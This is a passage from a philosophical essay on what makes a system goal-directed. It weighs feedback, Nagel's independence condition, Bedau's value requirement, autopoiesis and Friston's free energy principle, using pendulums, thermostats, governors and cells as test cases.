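where c comes from friction and w from the wind. The integral of the velocity is just the angle through which the pendulum has moved from the vertical. This has the form of the integral controller, with g/l in place of J, and it gives the same result. In a steady wind the velocity goes to exactly zero. So if the pendulum's goal is to hang vertically, it falls short by 5.7 degrees, but if its goal is to be at rest, it succeeds completely. Integral control therefore can't tell us whether the pendulum has a goal until we have decided, on some other ground, what the goal would be.

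It would also be too strict as a requirement, because it would exclude Watt's governor and the float valve, two standard examples of feedback.

### A separate energy supply, or a sensor?

Perhaps the difference lies in how the systems are built rather than in their mathematics. An obvious candidate is the separate energy supply, which brings back the 1943 distinction between active and passive behaviour. A rod on a horizontal table, where gravity cannot turn it, could have a sensor that measures its angle and a battery-powered motor that applies the torque gravity would exert on a pendulum at that angle. The rod would swing exactly as the pendulum does, but with its own energy supply.

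The energy supply does affect what the rod could do. An ordinary pendulum's swings can only shrink in still air, but a powered system can overshoot by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this in a light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback, which swings further and further to either side until it misses its target. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. But it would be strange to treat the ability to go wrong in this way as the mark of having a goal, and the candle flame has a supply of energy without using it to correct anything.

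A sensor that can be disconnected seems to be a more important difference between a thermostat and a pendulum. Rózsahegyi describes a ship's power steering in which one voltage represents the position of the wheel and another the position of the rudder. A device subtracts one from the other, and the amplified difference drives a motor that turns the rudder. If someone cuts the wire that carries the rudder's position, the motor still has power and the rudder still moves, but it no longer stops in the right place. A pendulum has no such wire, because gravity both supplies the torque and makes it depend on the angle, and neither can be removed without the other.

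A compass needle can be grouped with the pendulum or the thermostat, depending on what counts as the system. The earth's magnetic field turns the needle by force. An autopilot that steers by a magnetic sensor also depends on the field, but the field only affects the sensor, and the ship's machinery turns the ship. In the terms of the 1943 paper, the autopilot receives a signal from its goal and the needle does not.

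This is a real difference between the thermostat and the pendulum, but Rosenblueth and colleagues were not entitled to use it, because a behaviouristic method leaves out internal structure. A critic could also ask why the difference should matter for having a goal. The cooler and the cellar keep the room at the same temperature, and it isn't obvious that a wire gives one of them a purpose.

### Powers on control

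In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) thought that control differed in kind from other natural processes. He defined controlling something as bringing it to a predetermined state and actively keeping it there against any normal disturbance. He held that before servomechanisms, human beings and higher animals did this and "no other kind of natural system" did. He rejected the complaint that control theory treats people as if they were machines. In his view the machines were imitations of people, because engineers of the 1930s had to study what a human operator was doing before they could build a machine to do it.

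Powers's central claim is that control systems control their inputs, not their outputs. A thermostat controls the temperature at its own sensor. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the furnace stays off and the room gets cold. The sensor reading has to match the reference signal, and Powers called the reference signal in a living thing its purpose. He thought a diagram of Wiener's had misled a generation of life scientists by labelling the reference signal as the "input", which psychologists took to mean a sensory stimulus.

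Animals pressing a lever for food illustrate the claim. Suppose a rat gets a pellet for every ten presses and settles at two pellets a minute, which takes twenty presses. If the rat is controlling its rate of food, it should press forty times a minute when the experimenter demands twenty presses per pellet, and it should stop pressing when the experimenter gives it two free pellets a minute. Powers derived both predictions from his equations and reported that they agree with what experimenters find, which is that the pressing varies a great deal while the rate of food stays about the same.

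Powers used loop gain to measure how well a system controls. Loop gain is the effect of the input on the output multiplied by the effect of the output back on the input, and it is negative when the feedback opposes disturbances. For the room with the proportional cooler, the loop gain is −K/a, or −9, so the cooler cancels nine tenths of the disturbance and reduces the error from 2 degrees to 0.2. In Powers's experiments, people used a stick to control a bar of light on a screen while a computer generated a random disturbance. Their loop gain was typically at least 30 in magnitude, enough to cancel about 97 per cent of the disturbance.

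Cancelling disturbances well is not enough to make control different in kind, since the cellar also cancels nine tenths of the hot spell. If the cellar has no loop gain because it is merely part of the room's surroundings, then loop gain depends on where one draws the line between the system and its environment, and a pendulum has no natural place to draw it.

Powers's argument about changing the reference is better. The people in such an experiment could decide to hold the bar a little way off the mark, just as a pilot can keep the artificial horizon off centre to lose height. They can do this without any change in their surroundings, whereas a pendulum comes to rest somewhere new only if something outside it changes, such as the wind. This difference gives an observer a way to look for a purpose without opening the system up, which the steady error did not.

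On this test, though, an ordinary thermostat looks more like the pendulum than the pilot, because a person has to turn its dial. Powers accepted that artificial control systems get their reference from outside, but said that natural ones do not. The thermostat has no goal if having one means setting one's own reference, but it does have one if control is enough. In that case, it differs from the cellar in how little it takes to change the result. To warm the room by two degrees using the cellar, someone must warm the whole cellar by two degrees. With the thermostat, they only have to turn the dial slightly, and the furnace supplies the heat.

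## Can independent variables rule out the pendulum?

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff, and later Nagel, tried to state the difference between a thermostat and a pendulum as an exact condition on a system's variables. On their view, a goal-directed system coordinates variables that the laws of nature would otherwise let vary independently. Bedau examined six versions of this idea and argued that all of them fail.

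### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) called the relation "directive correlation". It applies where reaching a goal depends both on what a system does and on what its surroundings are doing, and only certain combinations of the two will succeed. With a for the action and e for the state of the environment, the goal follows only if

f(a, e) = 0

Take a gun that fires shells at 500 metres per second at an aircraft flying straight across its line of sight. The gun has to point ahead of the aircraft, because the aircraft keeps moving while the shell is in the air. Let a be the angle by which the gun leads the aircraft, and e the aircraft's speed. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the shell hits only if

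sin a − e/500 = 0

The gun must aim 11.5 degrees ahead of an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, and 17.5 degrees ahead of one flying at 150. If it aims 17.5 degrees ahead of the slower aircraft from a kilometre away, the shell passes about 105 metres in front of the aircraft.

No law of nature connects the two quantities, since a gun can point in any direction however an aircraft is moving. In a gun with automatic tracking, however, radar measures the aircraft's motion and motors turn the barrel accordingly. Only this mechanism makes the action match the environment, so that a and e satisfy the equation over a range of speeds.

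The equation must hold across a range of circumstances. A gun that had rusted in place might happen to point 11.5 degrees ahead of an aircraft crossing at 100 metres per second, and the equation would hold for that one shot. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, notes that Sommerhoff defined directive correlation by what would happen in other circumstances. If the aircraft had been flying at 150 metres per second, the rusted gun would have missed, but the tracking gun would still have hit.

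A counterfactual definition also allows for failure, because a gun can be tracking an aircraft even if a gust blows the shell wide. But it does not always settle what the goal is. Tugby discusses Scheffler's example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing ever comes out. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream. And if its owner had been about to offer it salmon when the mouse came out, it would have left the mouse alone, even though it had been waiting for one. Tugby doubts that anyone can repair the counterfactuals without mentioning goals again. This difficulty would remain even if independence did exclude the pendulum.

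Sommerhoff also thought that directive activity produces results "despite their inherent improbability". Stern (2020), in *A Sharper Image*, explains the improbability geometrically. The pairs of a and e that satisfy the equation form a curve, and a curve has no area, so a pair picked at random would almost certainly miss it. A real aircraft has some width, which thickens the curve into a narrow band. But Stern adds that the laws of physics have the same form. Gravity's torque on a pendulum matches the pendulum's angle exactly, at every angle, without any mechanism to arrange the match. So an exact match is a sign of a goal only if the two sides are independent.

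### Nagel's version

Nagel built independence into his account of goal-directed systems, which he gave in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised in two lectures in 1977. His main example is the water in a mammal's blood. Suppose a long drink adds three units of water an hour to the blood. If nothing else changed, the water content would rise above 90 per cent. Nagel called such a change a "primary variation". As Tugby sets out the analysis, a system is goal-directed if its other parts respond to primary variations in ways that keep it in its goal state or return it there. The kidneys could remove three more units an hour than before, or two more while the muscles release one less. The system is persistent because it makes up for the drink, and plastic because it can do so in more than one way.

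Since a marble in a bowl is also persistent and plastic, Nagel required the variables to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. This was partly a rule against counting one fact twice. If blood is 90 per cent water, it must be 10 per cent other things, so the two percentages are not separate variables.

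The same rule seems to separate the blood from the pendulum. Physics and chemistry alone do not fix how fast the kidneys work when the blood has a given water content, and diseased kidneys may work at the wrong rate. But the weight of a pendulum's bob and its angle from the vertical determine the force with which gravity pulls it back along its arc. If the bob weighs ten newtons, that force must be 1.7 newtons at ten degrees and 3.4 newtons at 20 degrees.

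Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure", and it is unclear, for one thing, which laws count. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel meant the *known* laws of nature, and that he accepted the resulting dependence on current knowledge as an honest admission about the state of science. Nagel wrote in 1961 that people reclassify systems as physics improves. Before Newton, they regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed that things had natural places. Nagel left it open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

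It would be odd if stones lost their goals when physicists discovered a law. Nagel could have avoided this by defining two variables as independent if no law, known or unknown, connects them. Goals would then not depend on what scientists know, and scientists could be mistaken about whether such a law exists.

### Adding variables and forces

Nagel was less clear about *which* variables have to be independent, and most of Bedau's six conditions are different answers to that question.

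The simplest proposal is that at least two independent variables must govern a goal-directed system. This excludes an ideal pendulum, so Bedau considers less ideal ones. The rubber pendulum hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the local temperature. The balloon pendulum hangs beneath a balloon, and the force of gravity on its bob changes slightly as the balloon rises and sinks. Temperature and air pressure vary independently of gravity, so both pendulums meet the condition, but neither seems any closer to having a goal. Bedau adds that most real pendulums also meet it, because air resistance or some other factor is always changing. He gives a marble in a bowl floating on a pond as another example.

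These examples defeat the condition as stated, although Nagel could have replied that the extra variables are the wrong kind. In his analysis, the relevant variables can disturb the goal state or make up for a disturbance. A change of altitude or temperature neither pushes the bob away from its resting position nor helps to bring it back. Ten kilometres up, gravity is about 0.3 per cent weaker than at sea level, but the bob still comes to rest directly below its support.

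Bedau's second condition takes account of this by requiring at least two independent *restoring* forces. The kidneys and the muscles supply two, but a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also meets the condition, because both gravity and the magnet pull the bob back. Bedau says that adding a magnet does not make a pendulum goal-directed, and it is hard to disagree. The condition is also too strict, since a thermostat that controls a single furnace has only one way to warm a cold room and so fails it. A second furnace would make the heating more reliable, but it is hard to see how it could give the thermostat a goal it did not already have.

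Gravity and the magnet pull the bob to the same place without working together, which suggests requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well as independent. Bedau objects that the kidneys and muscles would not meet this requirement. As he describes them, each responds directly only to the water content of the blood, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet. He acknowledges that this description is simplified, so a physiologist might find another link between the kidneys and muscles. Even then, the requirement would be wrong, because an animal without that link would still be regulating its blood's water content.

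### The disturbance and the response

Nagel objected that what restores the pendulum is not independent of what deflects it. Bedau's fourth condition generalizes this objection by requiring the deflecting variables to be independent of the restoring ones. He accepts that it excludes the rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums. But it also excludes the kidneys, a problem that the philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised against Nagel in 1976. A system can compensate reliably only if its response depends on the disturbance, so kidneys that worked at a rate unrelated to how much the animal drank would not be regulating anything.

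The condition may not exclude pendulums, although Bedau suggests that it does. He says that the disturbing and restoring forces on a pendulum are equal and opposite at each moment. That is true of a pendulum that has settled in a steady wind, but not of one in a gust. When a gust first strikes a bob hanging straight down, there is no restoring force. A second later, the same push may coincide with a strong restoring force. So if the deflecting variable is the force of the wind, it is independent of the restoring force, and the pendulum meets the condition.

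To exclude the pendulum, Nagel has to count the bob's displacement from the vertical as the deflecting variable. The laws of mechanics then seem to fix the response to a given displacement. For a thermostat, the corresponding variables are how many degrees too cold the room is and how much heat comes from the furnace, and the laws of nature permit any combination of those.

In 1977 Nagel answered Woodfield by adding an exception to his requirement. The deflecting and restoring variables must be independent, he now said, except for the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was Watt's governor. When the governor isn't connected to the steam engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms. The speed and the spread depend on each other only once someone has connected the two devices. If this dependence were a law of nature, Nagel said, the engine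 would no longer count as goal-directed. He also defended the distinction that the exception relies on, between laws of nature and regularities that hold only in specially arranged structures.

Bedau's counterexample is a marble in a bowl. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, a displaced marble no longer rolls back to where it was. The marble's return therefore depends on how the system is put together, just as the engine's steadiness does. So the marble in its bowl meets Nagel's revised condition, and Bedau thinks any other equilibrium system will too, because one can always take the system apart.

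### Is a shattered bowl like a disconnected governor?

Shattering the marble's bowl is more like blowing up the steam engine's boiler than like unhitching its governor. After someone unhitches the governor, the boiler still supplies steam, the engine still runs, and a worker can set the valve by hand to any position at any speed. The valve can still move, but its position no longer depends on the engine's speed. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing remains that could push the marble back. The restoring force on a flat floor is zero wherever the marble lies, so it does not vary at all and therefore does not vary independently of the marble's position.

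A better version of Bedau's objection doesn't depend on anything breaking. A marble three centimetres from the centre gets a harder push towards the middle in a steep bowl than in a shallow one, so the restoring force depends not only on the laws of nature and the marble's position but also on the shape of the bowl, which is a fact about how this particular system is built. Similarly, a pendulum on an orbiting spacecraft has no restoring force at any angle. Nagel therefore can't say that laws alone connect displacement and response in the pendulum while structure connects them in the engine, because the connection depends on both laws and structure in each system. I think this defeats his revised condition as he worded it.

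The governor also has more in common with a pendulum than Nagel's example suggests. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, treats each of its arms as a pendulum hanging from a rotating spindle, with the equation

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r θ′

Here θ is the arm's angle from the vertical, l is its length, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the ratio of the spindle's speed to the engine's, and r measures the friction. The first term is the outward effect of the rotation and the second is the pull of gravity. Once the arm has stopped rising or falling, the equation gives

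cos θ = g / (l n² ω²)

If the spindle turns as fast as the engine, 30-centimetre arms settle at about 34 degrees when the engine makes 60 revolutions a minute, and at about 52.5 degrees at 70. While the spindle turns with the engine, the laws of mechanics determine this angle as strictly as they determine the pull on a pendulum's bob. Weinberger points out that the arms have a stabilising negative feedback loop before anyone connects them to the steam.

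The dependence that someone can remove is in the joints, one between the engine and the spindle and another between the arms and the steam valve. Weinberger's model represents the engine's speed with a second equation:

I ω′ = P₁ − P

I is the rotational inertia, P₁ is the torque from the steam and P is the opposing torque from the load, such as a row of looms. If a worker disconnects the arms from the valve, the arms still rise when the engine speeds up, but their rise no longer reduces P₁.

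This suggests a narrower condition than Nagel's. It must be possible to stop the response from depending on the deviation while the source of the response keeps working. The engine meets this condition because the steam can keep driving the wheel after the governor stops controlling it. The kidneys meet it if they can keep removing water at a fixed rate when they no longer respond to the blood. The marble fails because any slope that can push it back pushes it in a direction that depends on where it is, and the pendulum fails for a similar reason.

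The condition concerns how a system is built, which a causal graph may not show. Weinberger compares the governor to a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Deeper water presses harder and drains faster, so the depth changes until as much water leaves as enters. In Weinberger's causal graphs, the load and the steam affect the engine's speed in the same pattern as the inflow and the outflow affect the depth. A plumber could make the outflow constant by blocking the drain and installing a pump, but that would replace the source of the response, whereas disconnecting the governor leaves the steam supply in place.

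### Complicated causes

Bedau's sixth condition, taken from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between the deflecting and restoring variables not be simple and direct. This seems to exclude the marble while still counting a guided missile or a woodpecker searching for grubs as goal-directed.

To refute it, Bedau describes a complicated pendulum. A steel bob hangs from a rubber band beneath a balloon and swings above an electromagnet, and a second pendulum is coupled to the first. The whole apparatus is in a gravity-free chamber. A waterfall far outside the chamber drives the generator that powers the magnet. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature, which changes the length of the rubber band. Bedau says one could add complications indefinitely without giving the pendulum a goal.

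A fair counterexample would need complications between the deflection of the bob and the response to it, but most of these complications lie elsewhere. The traffic changes the length of the rubber band wherever the bob is, and the waterfall powers the magnet whether or not anything has deflected the bob. When something does deflect it, the magnet pulls it back as directly as before. Suppose instead that the moving bob tipped a lever, the lever opened a valve, and water from the valve drove a wheel that pulled the bob back. That device is much more like a governor, and it is no longer obvious that it has no goal.

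The float valve in a toilet tank is a stronger objection to Van Gulick's condition. A rod joins the float to the valve, and few connections are simpler or more direct. Anyone who counts the float valve as goal-directed therefore cannot require complexity.

### What the six failures establish

Bedau concludes that no condition of this kind can work, because a system's causal dynamics do not determine whether it has a goal. His six cases show only that six conditions fail as he states them, and two of his counterexamples, the shattered bowl and the complicated pendulum, are weaker than the others. He says that his paper "Naturalism and Teleology" contains a general argument against any systems condition, and that similar conclusions apply to accounts based on internal structure, such as feedback loops, but these claims need separate support.

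His usual method is to add something to a pendulum and observe that it still has no goal. This is convincing for a magnet or a rubber band. But an engineer could turn a pendulum into an autopilot by adding one part at a time, and perhaps no single part would seem to make the difference. The autopilot could still be more goal-directed than the pendulum. Tugby is wary of drawing firm conclusions from such counterexamples, because they rely on intuitions about what counts as goal-directed.

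Later defenders of the approach have examined the system's parts more closely. Tugby reports the philosopher Justin Garson's observation that a ball is "internally homogenous", while a typical goal-directed system has distinct parts that make different contributions. That excludes a ball by itself, but a pendulum has a bob, a string and a pivot. Tugby himself suggests that a negative feedback mechanism is one way to realise Nagel's independence, and he finds it hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent of each other under the laws of nature. The governor's arms look like such a system, if Weinberger is right that they have a feedback loop even when they control nothing. Tugby could reply that his kind of feedback requires something like a sensor, which the arms by themselves lack. His proposal would then be close to the condition that someone can disconnect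 the response from the deviation.

That condition excludes the pendulum, but it admits some systems that many people would also want to exclude. Suppose that when a stretch of sea warms, more water evaporates and forms clouds, which shade the sea until it cools. The laws of nature permit any amount of cloud over a sea of any temperature, and clouds from elsewhere would shade the water just as well, so the shade need not depend on how warm the sea is. The sea therefore meets the condition. Tugby could accept this, since he thinks the water cycle may well be goal-directed. Bedau would say that the sea has no goal unless its steady temperature is good for something.

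## Must reaching the end be good for something, or keep the system alive?

Bedau thinks his six conditions failed because they left out value. In his view, a pendulum has no goal because its return to rest need not benefit anyone or anything. But a woodpecker's search for grubs feeds the woodpecker, a governor's control of a steam engine helps the engine's users, and temperature regulation benefits the mammal. Water running downhill may happen to benefit someone, but it would run downhill even if it benefited no one.

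### The marble as an organ and as an instrument

To test this diagnosis, Bedau imagines two cases that add value to a marble in a bowl without changing the mechanics. In the first, a creature's organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the creature keeps its balance if the object stays at the bottom. A sense of balance benefits the creature, and the organ normally provides a good one. In the second, people measure how stable a surface is by putting the bowl on it and watching the marble, and what they learn is useful to them.

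The marble moves under the same forces as before, but Bedau says the organ and the instrument have functions and are "at least parts of goal-directed systems". He concludes that the ordinary marble is not goal-directed, at least partly because value plays no appropriate role in its case.

One could reply that the marble gains its new status from the greater complexity of the system it now belongs to. Bedau answers that a solar system with many planets, rings and moons could contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. This is a good answer to the point about complexity, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. The creature already had the goal of staying upright, and the people already had the goal of measuring the surface, whereas a solar system has no goals for its parts to serve. So the marble may owe its new status to those goals rather than to the benefit the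 creature and the people receive.

To separate these explanations, we need a marble that benefits something without serving anything's goal. Suppose a marble plugs a crack in a hollow rock, which keeps rainwater in the hollow for a patch of moss. When the wind moves the marble, it rolls back and plugs the crack again. Its return is good for the moss, but that doesn't seem to give the marble a goal. Bedau can accept this, because he claims only that goal-directedness requires value, not that value is enough for it. His two cases therefore can't show that benefit makes an equilibrium system part of a goal-directed one.

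It is also unclear whether the marble itself has a goal in these cases. A part of a goal-directed system need not have goals, as a mammal's skull does not. Bedau says that the marble's behaviour has "a goal-directed quality" because it contributes to the goals of the creature or the person, but a coat peg also contributes to people's goals. It is safer to say that the marble has gained a function while the creature has the goal. Benefit also doesn't explain why a thermostat might have a goal when the measuring marble has none, because both are useful to their owners.

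### What "good for" means

Bedau gives a rough account of what it takes for X to be good for Y. Y must have interests of its own, X must promote those interests or be part of them, and what is good for Y must not depend on the value that anyone else places on Y. Water is good for a plant, although the plant presumably has no attitude to water. Bedau denies that water is good for a whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs a continual supply of it to keep existing, because a whirlpool has no interests.

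On this account, which things can have goals depends on which things have interests. Bedau counts people, other animals and apparently plants as having interests, but not stones or solar systems. He says that explaining the difference would require a theory of value, which he doesn't provide. He does note, for example, that if observers project value onto nature, they may be projecting goals onto it too. He also points out that the value need not be ethical. Water is neither just nor fair to a plant, but a botanist can find out whether it makes the plant healthier.

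Many philosophers since Aristotle have explained a thing's good by its natural function or end. If Bedau then explains ends by what is good, the explanations seem circular. He has three replies. First, his account can be combined with a theory of value that doesn't involve ends. Second, even a theory that does involve them might avoid the circle, depending on the details. Third, the theories could still be informative if they were circular, because people can understand what a goal is without realising that goals involve value, and they would learn something by discovering the connection.

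The third reply is right about how theories can inform us, but it does not help with disputed cases. If we say that a plant has interests and a whirlpool has none because the plant's activities are directed towards its survival and growth, we are using goal-directedness to identify interests. We cannot then use interests to decide what is goal-directed. For disputed cases Bedau needs his first reply, and therefore a theory of interests that doesn't mention goals.

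### Ends that are good for nobody

Suppose a navy launches a homing torpedo with a very long-lasting battery, and then everyone who had a stake in the war dies. The torpedo keeps patrolling and turns towards any ship it detects. Sinking those ships would do nobody any good, but the torpedo seems to be pursuing them exactly as it did during the war.

Bedau allows for this in a note, where he says that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value, because an appropriate person might merely have believed or intended it to be. The navy intended the torpedo to be useful, so the torpedo can still count as having a goal. But this changes the diagnosis a good deal, because the original idea was that a goal-directed system's behaviour provides a real benefit, and now a mistaken belief in a benefit may be enough.

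A device that works by accident is a harder case for Bedau. Imagine a toy car with a microphone meant to make it stop when someone claps. Because of a wiring fault, it instead steers towards the loudest steady sound in the room, which is a radio, and follows the radio if someone moves it. Nobody intended this or benefits from it, so Bedau has to say the car only behaves *as if* it had a goal. But if an engineer had wired an identical car this way on purpose, as a present for a child, that car could have a goal. Bedau would accept this, since he holds that a system's causal dynamics do not settle whether it is goal-directed. Anyone who thinks both cars are homing in on the radio has a reason to reject his condition.

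### Self-production

Another approach locates the value in the system itself. A living thing has to keep working in order to exist, so some of what happens to it helps it continue and some harms it. This could supply the theory of interests that Bedau left out.

Barandiaran and Rama show why a theory of goals needs a standard of this kind. If a system's goal were simply its attractor, the state it tends to move towards, the system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal. They add that the primary goal of every living thing would be to die. A pendulum has no standard of success apart from where it tends to go, whereas an animal that starves has failed at something even though it has reached a very stable state.

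The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called the relevant kind of organisation autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell is the standard example. Its chemical reactions make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together so the reactions can continue. If the reactions stop, the membrane decays and the contents drift apart. Followers of this approach call such a system operationally closed, meaning that each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. They also call it precarious, because the processes would break down without each other.

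A pendulum's swinging does not make its bob or string, and the pendulum would not fall apart if it stopped. A candle flame comes closer to maintaining itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. But the flame does not make the wick or the wax, and it cannot replace them when they run out.

Varela and Andreas Weber argued in 2002 that self-production gives organisms purposes of their own. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, replied that self-production is not enough. At any moment a system either has a self-producing organisation or has lost it, so self-production alone does not explain how things can be better or worse for the system, or how it can act because they are getting worse.

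An imaginary cell holds 60 units of fuel, burns three a minute and absorbs one a minute from the water around it, so it has half an hour to live. It repairs its membrane in the same way throughout, and judged by self-production alone, it is doing as well after 29 minutes as after one. A second cell starts in the same state but has a mechanism that responds to its falling fuel. After 20 minutes, with 20 units left, it swims to richer water, where it absorbs four units a minute and its store begins to grow. Real bacteria do something similar when they swim towards sugar.

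Di Paolo called what the second cell has "adaptivity". Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, quote his definition, which one can restate with a single variable. Let v be the distance between the system's present state and the limit beyond which it cannot survive. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances and when v is small, distinguish between

dv/dt < 0 and dv/dt > 0

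that is, between approaching the limit and moving away from it. It acts on the difference so that an approach slows down or turns into a retreat before v reaches zero.

This is the viability-regulating sense of "adaptive", and it is the strongest claim so far that goals require adaptiveness. It improves on Ashby's account, which seemed to count a fish as adapting when a warm sea merely kept its temperature steady, because Di Paolo requires the organism to do the regulating. The candle flame also fails his condition, since it does nothing different when it is about to go out.

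Running out of fuel seems bad for the first cell too, whether or not anything in the cell detects it, and Bedau would say the same about a plant without water. But something can have interests without doing anything to pursue them, so this doesn't show that any of the cell's behaviour is directed towards getting fuel.

According to Barandiaran and Moreno, a basic metabolism may be enough to explain where teleology and norms come from, but adaptivity also needs a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of the organism. The second cell's fuel sensor would be an example, since someone could disable it and leave the cell's chemistry and ability to swim intact. A similar separability distinguishes a governor from a pendulum. So Di Paolo's condition seems to require that a separable mechanism does the compensating, and that it protects the system's own existence.

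### Surprise and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle describes pendulums and organisms with the same mathematics. It starts from the idea that anything that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states. A fish is nearly always in water, so being on land is an improbable state for it. "Surprise" is the technical term for a measure of this improbability, and it need not involve any feeling.

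A system often can't calculate how improbable its situation is, because it does not know everything about its surroundings. Free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise and is easier to reduce. (It is a measure of information, and only an analogue of the free energy of thermodynamics.) Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, give a formula for it, which in a slightly shorter notation is

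F = −log P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

Here o is what the system observes and s is the state of its surroundings. The first term is the surprise. Q(s) is the system's current belief about its surroundings, P(s | o) is the belief that the observation would justify, and KL measures the gap between them, which is never negative.

Suppose a lizard's model has it in the shade 90 per cent of the time and in the sun the other 10. In the model, it feels hot on 10 per cent of occasions in the shade and 90 per cent in the sun, or 18 per cent overall. If it now feels hot, the surprise is −log 0.18, or about 1.71 using natural logarithms. If it still thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is in the shade, the gap term adds 0.37, bringing its free energy to 2.08. The lizard can reduce this in two ways. It can revise its belief to a 50 per cent chance of shade, as its model justifies, which removes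 the gap and leaves 1.71. Or it can move into the shade and feel cool, and once its belief fits the new observation, its free energy is only 0.20. Friston and his colleagues call the whole process, including the action, active inference.

This formula has no term for harm. Feeling hot counts against the lizard only because it is improbable on the lizard's model. For an organism that has survived, improbable states are often also harmful, but the mathematics also applies to things that nothing can harm. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience (2024)* compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which is a general description and not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. On this interpretation, a pendulum minimises free energy, but this is not evidence that it has a goal.

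### Two clocks on a beam

In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step. Each pendulum slightly moves the beam, which moves the other pendulum. If someone holds the beam still, the pendulums no longer affect each other. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use such clocks to ask whether the free energy principle applies too widely to explain what is special about organisms.

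The beam acts as what statisticians call a Markov blanket. For anyone who knows how the beam is moving, learning about one pendulum gives no further information about the other. A cell's membrane plays a similar role between the cell's interior and its surroundings. Once the clocks are in step, one could work out either one's state from the other's, so Kirchhoff and colleagues are willing to describe each pendulum as inferring what the other is doing. They call this "mere active inference".

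They deny that it makes the pendulums autonomous, because a pendulum cannot change its relation to its surroundings. Organisms engage in "adaptive active inference", which means choosing between actions according to the free energy expected from each. Their example is an animal that can't swim, standing on a riverbank. It can't learn about drowning from experience, so it has to keep away from the edge by modelling what would happen if it fell in. A pendulum with this ability would leave its beam and look for another beam whose slight movements showed that it held other pendulums.

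Kirchhoff and colleagues add that the ultimate aim of adaptive behaviour is, "perhaps counterintuitively", to become like a Huygens pendulum, in a world so predictable that there is nothing left to decide. They mention the sea squirt, which is said to eat its own brain once it has attached itself to a suitable spot. This is an odd result, because their account is meant to identify what organisms have and pendulums lack. If predictability were all that mattered, death would be close to the best outcome. To explain why an animal avoids death, Kirchhoff and colleagues have to assume a model on which the animal expects to be alive, and this assumption has the same role in their account as value has in Bedau's.

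Planning ahead is also different from staying alive. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that organisms must have models of the future because they react to disturbances that threaten their essential variables. But a thermostat reacts to disturbances without a model of the future, and it isn't obvious why kidneys would need one. Conversely, a heating controller could use the weather forecast to compare several schedules for the next day and choose the best. It would be planning, though its own survival would not depend on the temperature of the house.

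### Planning or viability?

Later authors disagree about whether planning or viability matters more. For Beni and Friston, goal-directedness depends on how far ahead a system's model predicts. They accept that a cup of hot tea cooling to room temperature is goal-directed in a basic sense, although its rate of cooling depends only on the present temperature difference and it has no expectations about what it will do. A person who adds cold milk to the tea is goal-directed in a fuller sense, because she acts on a belief about how the milk will change the temperature. On this account, the pendulum would presumably also be goal-directed in the basic sense, and adaptiveness would distinguish kinds of goal-directedness without being required for all of them.

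Kiverstein and colleagues are more cautious about pendulums and steam-engine governors. They say one can model these systems as making inferences, but that this is "only a description". They think organisms differ because organisms produce themselves and are adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, and they hope the free energy principle can provide the mathematics for this. As an example, they describe a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues in which an artificial bacterium learned to swim towards food by minimising expected free energy.

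They also discuss two objections to using the principle in this way. The first is that organisms change irreversibly through growth, metamorphosis and learning, while a system that returns to a steady state keeps no trace of its history. The second is from Aguilera and colleagues, who argue that the mathematics applies only when a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, whereas an organism actively controls the exchange. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the principle is very general, and that an adaptive system may move between temporary patterns without settling into one. They acknowledged in 2022 that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built models of this kind.

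In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all be describable in terms of probable steady states, so such a description can't identify the systems that maintain themselves. They define goal-directedness as a bias in a system's organisation towards states that support its viability. They explicitly exclude "mere relaxation to equilibrium", which rules out pendulums and cooling tea. On their account, a system can be goal-directed without planning, even if it only restores itself after a disturbance. It becomes an *agent* when it produces an internal structure that lets it act in advance.

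This division seems better, since an animal that shivers when it is cold does not need to compare possible futures. López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose ways to test whether a system maintains itself. An experimenter would damage a part that the system relies on and see whether the system restores or replaces it. A cell can reseal a small hole in its membrane, but a thermostat cannot repair a cut wire. The paper does not report applying these tests to any system.

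### Behaviour that endangers its bearer

Many goals have little to do with staying alive, and some conflict with it. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. A hunger striker refuses food to change a government's policy, and may pursue this goal more persistently and flexibly than most people pursue food.

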